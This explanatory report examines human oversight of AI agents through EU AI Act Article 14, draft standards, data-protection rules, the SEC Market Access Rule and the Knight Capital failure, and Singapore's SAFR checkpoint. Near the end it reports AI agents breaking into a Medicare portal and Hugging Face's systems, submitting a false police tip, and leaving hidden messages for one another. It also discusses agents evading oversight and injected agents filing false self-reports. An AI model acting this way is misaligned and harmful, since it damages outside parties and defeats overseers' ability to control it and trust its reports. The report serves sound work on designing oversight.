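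Police also may not use such a system's output as the sole basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, so an officer needs more than the match to make an arrest. But if police ask for permission 48 hours after the search, a refusal can end the use of the system without undoing what officers have already done with the result.

### The missing standard

Providers who want something more definite than Article 14 are waiting for a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

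prEN 18229-1 was the draft European standard meant to cover human oversight. Its January 2026 working version covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The version released for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and its cover carries a warning that it "is not a European Standard".

The rules on human oversight have moved to another draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Older guides place them in prEN 18229-1, which now contains rules about logs. The Serbian standards body ISS (2026) registered prEN 18229-3 as a new project in March, when its scope still included transparency. Germany's standards body, DIN, published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October.

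DIN's contents list for the new draft suggests that it was written with agents, or at least fast systems, in mind. The list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which could help fill the gap in Buscemi and colleagues' list. For biometric systems, a clause covers technically preventing the release of identifications that nobody has reviewed, which would turn the two-person rule into a pre-execution check.

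To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let some delayed standards skip the formal vote if the public comment stage ends positively. They then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first published version may therefore not reflect every criticism, and a company that designed its oversight around that version might soon have to revise its oversight.

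CEN and CENELEC adopted a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). It covers how providers should organise their compliance work, but does not specify what a recruiter must be able to see or stop.

### Does Article 14 suit AI agents?

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a system that makes a recommendation and waits for a person to decide. A recruiter can read a ranking of applicants, disagree with it and choose somebody else. But an agent may have emailed the applicants, updated the database and closed the vacancy before the recruiter has reviewed a single applicant.

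*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved. Agents make these assumptions less reliable because they acquire new tools, adapt to new situations and combine products from several suppliers. The paper concludes that the oversight provisions appear ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

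Its opening example shows why a stop button may be the wrong remedy. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Over a month, the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version with a second AI agent as its "CEO" did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

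A person watching could have stopped the PlayStation transaction, but most of the sales would have looked ordinary one at a time, because the failure was in the pattern across them. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but an agent that ranks job applicants could also go wrong gradually. The recruiter might have a working stop button throughout and never see a reason to press it.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* raises two further problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, could teach an agent to evade oversight, and an agent's behaviour may drift after release in ways its provider cannot trace. A provider must show that its system complies, which it cannot do for behaviour it cannot trace, so the paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On this reading, providers may not lawfully sell such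 agents for high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not leave them unregulated.

Others reply that the critics read too much into Article 14, which requires effective human oversight but does not require anyone to follow the model's reasoning as it happens. A provider can block the worst actions with limits outside the model and have people oversee the rest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* itself recommends enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model, where the model's output cannot override them.

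*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum run by the European Commission, develops this into a design. Software would permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and would record the reason. The post argues that a log nobody reads, or a queue that flags every event, would not satisfy Article 14. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the same forum, adds that software could continuously check whether human oversight is available and working. These are forum users' views and have no official standing, but engineers can already build the controls they describe.

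Reversibility is a sensible guide to which actions the agent should send to a person. The recruitment agent could arrange interviews by itself, because a recruiter can move them the next day, but it would have to wait for approval before sending a rejection or deleting an application. The text of Article 14 supports this approach, since it requires oversight measures to match the risks and the context, and lets the overseer "disregard, override or reverse" an output. If nobody can reverse an action, the overseer has power over it only if they can disregard or override the agent's decision beforehand.

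This reply is convincing for actions such as emails, payments and deletions, which a harness can hold, but weaker for judgements. A gate can hold a rejection until a recruiter clicks to approve it, but this does not show whether the ranking behind the rejection was fair. To judge that, the recruiter still needs the first three abilities in Article 14(4), which external limits on the agent do not provide.

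Limiting an agent is also different from overseeing it. If software blocks every deletion and nobody looks at what the agent does, the provider has reduced a risk, as Article 9 requires, but no natural person has overseen anything. Under the EDPS's definition of oversight, at least one person must actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene, so an agent whose permitted actions nobody examined would probably not qualify as overseen. The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

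The two sides disagree mainly about how much of an agent's work a person has to see before oversight is "effective". No authority has given a full answer. By early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and the Commission's help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary". Regulators cannot enforce Article 14 against a recruitment agent until December 2027, so a court ruling on this question is some years away.

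### Decisions about people

Data protection law approaches oversight from the side of the person affected, and parts of it have applied for years. It asks whether a human took a real part in a particular decision. Three versions now differ in what they count as an automated decision:

| Law | Applies from | When the rules on automated decisions apply | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | The decision is based "solely" on automated processing | A prohibition with three exceptions |
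| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | There is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice, access to information and, in many cases, a right to opt out |

All three apply only to decisions with serious consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. It allows a company to automate them if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view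 and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are "solely" automated. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. In the authorities' view, human involvement has to be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

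On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have lost the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender might not have known how the score was calculated.

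The ruling matters for any agent whose advice people nearly always follow. If a recruitment firm's agent scores applicants and employers reject everyone below 60, the firm could be making automated decisions even though a human at each employer sends the rejections. Whether the ruling applies is less clear when one employer both produces and uses the score, but a recruiter who always follows the score would struggle to show meaningful involvement in either case.

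Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

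The UK law is also more permissive than the EU's. A company can generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, the law therefore guarantees human intervention only after the decision has been made, and only if the person affected asks for it.

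California's rules describe the human reviewer's job in the most detail. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer fails any part of this test, the business must give people the protections that apply to automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

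A recruiter who approves every rejection unread clearly fails the second part. An investigator could show this from the records if the recruiter had decided 300 cases in ten minutes. The employer may then have to give notice and let applicants opt out, or in some cases offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, but the rejections are not necessarily unlawful. A business can therefore choose between real human involvement and the duties that come with automation, a choice it does not have for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

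None of these data protection rules would apply to the £40,000 payment. They protect individuals from decisions made about them, and in that example one company is paying another's invoice.

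## When has a regulator required a check before the action?

The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify biometric matches before anyone acts on them, but otherwise leaves providers to decide whether to build in a check before an action takes effect. US securities regulators have, since 2011, required stockbrokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach an exchange. Trading software was already placing orders too quickly for a person to approve each one, so the rule is a useful precedent for AI agents.

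### The Market Access Rule

A broker that trades directly on a US exchange uses an identifier and is legally responsible for all trading under it. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds use their identifiers. In an arrangement called naked access, a customer's orders went to the exchange without any check by the broker. Some brokers relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

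In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which ended naked access. To illustrate the danger, the SEC (2010) noted that trading software could place more than 1,000 orders a second. It calculated that if a faulty program repeated an order for 300 shares at $20 each and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

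The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent:

- orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit set in advance, for a customer or for the broker itself;
- orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders;
- orders that break a regulation that applies before an order is placed, or that involve securities the broker or customer may not trade;
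- use of the trading systems by unauthorised people.

Software is well suited to enforcing a capital limit because it can identify an order that would breach the limit before the order is sent. The SEC considered controls inadequate if they took effect only after a trade.

The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can hand some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to run them, but it can no longer rely on a hedge fund's promise. It must keep a written description of its controls, review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify annually that they comply.

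The rule contains no figures for the limits. Each broker chooses its own, and the SEC can later argue that they were not reasonable.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with the rule, its software flooded the market with orders that no customer had placed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

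The fault was in an automated router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, but did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

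In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers running the router. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

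When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a count to stop it. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

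Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. An internal system began emailing a group of them at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, so a user had to know each limit to spot a breach. It produced no automatic alerts, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

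Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. The team was on the loop and had 45 minutes to intervene, but Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One attempted fix made the problem worse, because the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

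### Which check was missing?

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but those checks could not have caught this error because the 212 customer orders were valid. The error arose inside the router, and Knight had very few controls between the router and the market. It had a price limit there, but the limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

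The most direct remedy would have been to compare the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Suppose a customer wants to buy Q shares. The router has already bought E of them and has orders for another W waiting in the market. Before it sends a further order for n shares, a check could require

E + W + n ≤ Q

If the customer wanted 500 shares and Knight had already bought 500, the check would block every further order. It would have stopped the excess orders on 1 August from the start. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

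The other missing check was a limit on the firm's total exposure that could block new orders automatically. Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders within a second, and a limit of $200 million would have stopped them in under a minute and a half.

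A limit of this kind also works when nobody has foreseen the fault. The SEC pointed out that a second technician could have noticed the forgotten server, but that precaution would not help with a different bug. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices. It improved the controls on that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

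The Market Access Rule already required Knight to have controls against duplicate orders and breaches of a firm-wide capital limit. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and wrongly concluded that they met the rule. The staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate in March 2012, when Knight was still breaking the rule, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

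In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so the loss was a much stronger warning to other brokers. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls, including whether its capital limits could block orders automatically.

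### Limits too high to matter

Merrill Lynch had the kind of check that Knight lacked, but set some of its limits so high that they had no effect. For one stock that normally traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' worth of trading. The SEC found that Merrill's mistaken orders had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and in September 2016 the firm agreed to pay $12.5 million.

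The SEC had good reasons not to write the figures into the rule. An order of 100,000 shares is routine for a large company's stock and almost certainly a mistake for a tiny one's, and a fixed figure would soon be out of date. But a broker that chooses its own limits has an incentive to set them too high, because a customer whose genuine order is blocked by a low limit complains the same day, while nobody may notice for years that a limit is too high.

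A regulator could reduce this problem without setting the limits itself by requiring firms to justify each limit against normal activity. That comparison would have immediately exposed Merrill's limit of 5 million shares. The regulator could also ask how often each limit had blocked an order, and have firms send oversized test orders to see whether the check stops them. Test orders would help because a limit that has never blocked an order may be either well chosen or useless.

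The same could happen with the £10,000 approval rule. If a regulator required companies to have an approval threshold for agents' payments but let them choose the amount, a company could set it at £5 million and comply on paper.

### Would a similar rule work for AI agents?

Several conditions made the Market Access Rule workable. Orders had to pass through a gateway that the broker could control, and the limits were measurable. The broker was a licensed firm that was responsible for the gateway and had to keep records that an inspector could examine.

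An agent that pays invoices comes close to meeting the first condition, because a bank transfer has to pass through a bank or payment firm. Most other agents do not meet it. For example, an agent could leak a customer file through an email, a web form or a program it had written itself, and no single company handles all of those routes. A regulator could require the agent's user to close off the alternative routes, but it would have to inspect each user's setup to know whether this had worked.

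A bank may not know that it is dealing with an agent. In November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, warned consumers not to give agents their login details. He said a bank does not know whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following the customer's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. This resembles naked access, in which orders arrived under a broker's identifier but the broker had not checked them.

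MAS plans to develop a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check whom an agent represents, what it is authorised to do and how reliable it is. The bank could then give agents their own channel, with narrower permissions than the customer has. A bank can already limit the damage with a daily cap on transfers, which works whether a person or an agent is using the password.

Limits on money are also the easiest to measure, because a check can compare the amount, the payee's account and the day's total with fixed values. A check could limit how many records an agent deletes in an hour in the same way, but it cannot determine whether a rejected job applicant deserved an interview.

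Even measurable limits need to vary between agents. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase argued that controls should reflect each agent's capabilities, connections, autonomy and potential for harm, and that sound practices should not be read as a uniform set of controls. The bank has an obvious interest in flexibility, but the SEC's rule already allows it by imposing the same duty on every broker and letting each choose its limits. Given the Merrill Lynch case, it would be unwise to allow that flexibility without also checking the limits brokers choose.

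Financial regulators know which firm to hold responsible for a bank's own agent. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said in November 2026 that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*. Responsibility is less clear when a customer's agent goes beyond its instructions, and Chia raised this as an open question the next day. Outside finance, there is often no licensed firm. For example, no licensing body was responsible for inspecting how PocketOS connected its coding agent to Railway.

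JPMorgan Chase also notes that many governance practices assume a firm has enough information and technical ability to evaluate its agents, which may not be true if another company built them. This is a serious objection to rules that require firms to understand how an agent reaches its decisions, but a weaker one to a check at the gateway. A broker can block a hedge fund's order for exceeding a credit limit without seeing the fund's trading program, and a bank can block a transfer without knowing which model requested it.

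Written records let an inspector find a missing check before it leads to an accident. Knight's written description of its controls omitted important systems, and until July 2012 it left out a trading desk that had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Staff had to spend considerable time correcting the document before they could assess the controls it described. A company with dozens of agents could easily have the same problem, since each new tool or credential gives an agent a way to act that the document may not mention.

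Regulators could therefore adapt the SEC's rule fairly easily to agents that make payments or trade securities. Such a rule would be far harder to write for general office assistants, whose actions don't pass through a common gateway and often have no measurable limit. For those assistants, a regulator might do better to start with a few specific actions, such as deleting a live database, and require the companies that host the databases to hold such requests until a person confirms them.

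### Singapore's SAFR paper

On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which describes how a check before the action could work for AI agents in finance. It is an industry paper, and banks have no supervisory duty to follow it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and does not indicate what future guidance might contain.

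The paper covers agents that might start payments, submit trading orders, approve credit or settle insurance claims, according to Fintech News Singapore. It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent has to submit a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what it intends to do, its reasons and the supporting evidence.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the components that process this record. Before any other check, one component looks the agent up in a register of recognised agents. The next retrieves the rules that apply to the proposed action, which define the agent's authority. These rules come from regulations, the institution's own policies, the product's terms and the user's mandate to the agent. A mandate might allow an agent only to pay existing suppliers up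 to £10,000 each.

A "disposition engine" then evaluates the action against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the proposed action |
|---|---|
| Deny | The software blocks it |
| Escalate | The software sends it to a person for review |
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead |
| Observe | It goes ahead, but the software flags it for monitoring |

Some of the rules have definite answers, such as whether a payment is within a limit. Others are closer to judgements, such as whether the agent has good enough evidence, and for these the software can often give only a probability. This account comes from Boksic (2026), *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, which quotes the paper at length but appears on the website of a company that sells related monitoring software.

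Boksic says the outcome depends on whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. The £40,000 payment to a changed account number would score badly on at least three of these five factors, so a sensible configuration would send it to the finance director. A £60 payment to a regular stationery supplier could go ahead. "Observe" detects a problem without preventing it, so it suits only actions that someone can correct later.

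The paper criticises how institutions now escalate decisions to people, describing it as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. Knight's 97 emails fit that description. Under SAFR, the review comes before the action, so an unread request should delay a payment instead of letting it through. The institution still has to keep the number of requests low enough for its reviewers to read them properly.

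Every decision goes into an audit log that the software can add to but not rewrite, and that shows signs of any tampering. The log contains:

- the governance envelope as the agent submitted it;
- the mandate against which the software checked the action;
- the outcome, the rules applied and the reason for the result;
- the time taken at each stage.

The times could be especially useful. If they cover the human review, an auditor could see that someone approved a £40,000 payment in two seconds.

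A weakness of this design is that the agent writes its own envelope. Boksic reports that the paper acknowledges that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make an agent submit a false but consistent account of what it has done. The software would then apply its rules to false information. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's calls to other systems. Boksic's employer sells such records, but the advice is sound, since an agent's account of its own work is only model output.

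Institutions can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. They can build their agents to produce the record before each action, or they can put a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their outgoing calls. The gateway is safer if the agent might skip a step, provided the agent has no other route to the payment system.

Companies including Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and Manulife contributed examples of how they had used the framework or might use it. In October, Tan (2026) reported in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS had since released an open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with. These are signs of interest, but they do not show how many dangerous actions the checkpoint would stop or how many harmless ones it would delay.

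MAS has also proposed rules with more force. Its *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) announced a consultation on guidelines that would set supervisory expectations for all financial institutions, including their use of AI agents. The announcement lists human oversight, testing and monitoring among the controls firms should have, in proportion to the risk, but does not mention a mandatory checkpoint before each action.

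MAS plans a controlled trial, separate from SAFR, that may show whether such a requirement would be practical. In the trial, a company's agent could monitor the company's cash, decide when to move money and carry out the transfers. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction. A licensed firm would control the gateway, as under the Market Access Rule, and the customer could not switch off the bank's check.

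## What can be proved and punished afterwards?

Some bad payments will get past every check. The company, its auditor or a court then has to work out from records what happened and who was responsible. To decide whether the finance director really oversaw a payment, they need to know what the director saw and could change, how long the director had to decide, and what happened next. The AI Act's logging rules do not expressly require most high-risk systems to record all of this.

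### Why a complete log can fail to answer a question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether a human could intervene. To pass, the record must sort events into the categories the law uses, for example by marking a file as personal data. It must also capture the relation the answer depends on, such as whether an approver's authority was still valid when they gave approval.

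In Janssen's terms, a record answers a question only if some procedure can derive the correct answer from that record in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two situations with different answers leave the same record. Suppose one company's harness holds each payment until the director decides, while another's shows the payment on the director's screen for a second and then sends it regardless. Both logs contain the line "15:02:14, £40,000 payment sent, permitted". Only the first company's director could have stopped the payment, but nobody can tell from the logs which company that is.

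A tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not whether anyone could have stopped the payment it records. Janssen also predicts that logging more events of the same kind will help less and less.

Janssen claims only that a record needs both features, not that they are enough, since a record with both can still be false or incomplete. The claim is also nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes a bare log that lacks the information needed to answer each question. Evidence is needed to establish whether companies' real logs are that bare. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions from three kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

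### Two records of one approval

Suppose the agent requests a £40,000 payment to an account ending in 9082, although the supplier's usual account ends in 4417. The finance director approves it. One approval system might record this:

```
15:02:14   payment 8841   £40,000   APPROVED   finance director
```

A better system might record the same approval like this:

```
payment           8841, £40,000, to account ending 9082
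category          payment to an outside party, above the £10,000 threshold,
                  company cannot reverse it once the bank accepts
shown on screen   supplier's name, amount, account ending 9082
not shown         account on file (ending 4417), source of the new number
approver          finance director, authority valid at time of decision
options           approve, refuse, return to accounts staff
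payment held      from 14:31:02 until a decision
screen opened     15:02:11
decision          approved, 15:02:14
sent to bank      15:02:15, same amount and account
bank accepted     15:02:17, with the bank's own reference number
```

The first entry records who approved the payment and when. An auditor can establish from the second that the director had the authority to refuse, a button for doing so, and enough time to decide. It also shows that the director spent three seconds on the payment and that the screen omitted the fact most likely to reveal the fraud. The director could have exercised oversight but barely did, and whoever designed the screen shares the blame.

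The second entry is therefore adequate evidence, even though it embarrasses the company. A company that expects a fine may prefer to keep the first entry.

If the software does not record what a person saw and whether they could still intervene, that record usually cannot be created later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, an online discussion on a European Commission forum, one contributor points out that these facts exist only at the moment of decision. Six months later, the company may have redesigned the approval screen and replaced the model.

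Even the better record could not prove that the director checked the account number. Three seconds is strong evidence that the director did not, but the director could also have spent three minutes without checking it.

### How an auditor tests a control

An auditor can test the design of the £10,000 rule by reading the policy and the harness's settings. To test whether the rule operated, the auditor has to look at what happened to payments over a period.

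The best starting point is the bank's list of payments above £10,000, because an auditor who starts from the approval log will never come across a payment that had no approval. Software can match the whole list against the approvals. The auditor then needs a sample for questions that take judgement, such as whether the approver had enough information. If a fraction d of approvals are defective, a random sample of n contains at least one with a probability of about

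1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With 2% defective, a sample of 25 has only a 40% chance of including one, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%.

The auditor should also submit a test payment without an approval to see whether the harness blocks it, and look for other credentials that can pay suppliers. The auditor should check past settings as well, since a threshold that is correct on the day of the audit may have been £50,000 for most of the summer. These checks require access to the bank's records, the approval records, the list of credentials and the change history, as well as permission to run tests on a working system. If a company offers only its policy and a demonstration, the auditor can test how the control is designed but not whether it worked in practice.

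Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, shows how far practice can fall short of the rules. Australian law gave the agency 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. The national audit office found that it had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. An internal audit had already found delays in September 2023 and recommended a central register of suspected breaches. The agency reported the recommendations as closed a month later, but the national auditors had not verified that it had carried them out, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

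AI companies have largely decided how much outsiders may examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. The researchers could help explain that week, but their review cannot show how the company's controls worked during the rest of the year. The auditors promised in the White House Accord will be much more useful if they can choose their own sample.

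Until recently the European Commission was in a similar position. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models in May 2026, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to one of Anthropic's.

### How outsiders learned of the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

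OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, at 2:42 am Australian time, it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. The team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and had read program files and written a small test file. Staff at the agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email arrived.

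Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay between the company's discovery of the breach and its notification. "The AI agent found a way around those blocks," Albanese told reporters, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. He added that the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

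The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, not individual medical histories. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor but the incident very serious, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, shut down the automated test that had produced the tip, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and said Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

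The two delays were almost equally long but had different causes:

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Company told the authority | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to find | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time to report | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

A rule requiring companies to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it would have shortened the delay by four weeks in Australia but only eight days in Philadelphia. Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. To discover incidents earlier, a company has to monitor its agents while they work or review the records much sooner.

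Neither authority discovered the problem on its own. The police's spam filter caught the tip without anyone learning that an AI had written it, and Services Australia learned of the breach only from OpenAI.

Searching old records for cases of models reaching outside systems is a large task. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The earliest dated from April, months before Anthropic began its review on 23 July.

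Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and recognised that an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not yet know which model was involved, according to a statement quoted in Scientific American. OpenAI identified the agent as its own after an investigation. In another case, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a German wiki. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI knew about this for weeks before Reuters reported it, then said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

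Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Can Australia punish the breach?

OpenAI has so far faced no penalty in Australia. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but Marles said the government would have to examine how the law treats unauthorised access gained "in an unintended way". If OpenAI did not intend the intrusion, prosecutors may struggle to apply an offence written for human hackers. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician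 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should consider enforcing the existing intrusion laws before writing new ones.

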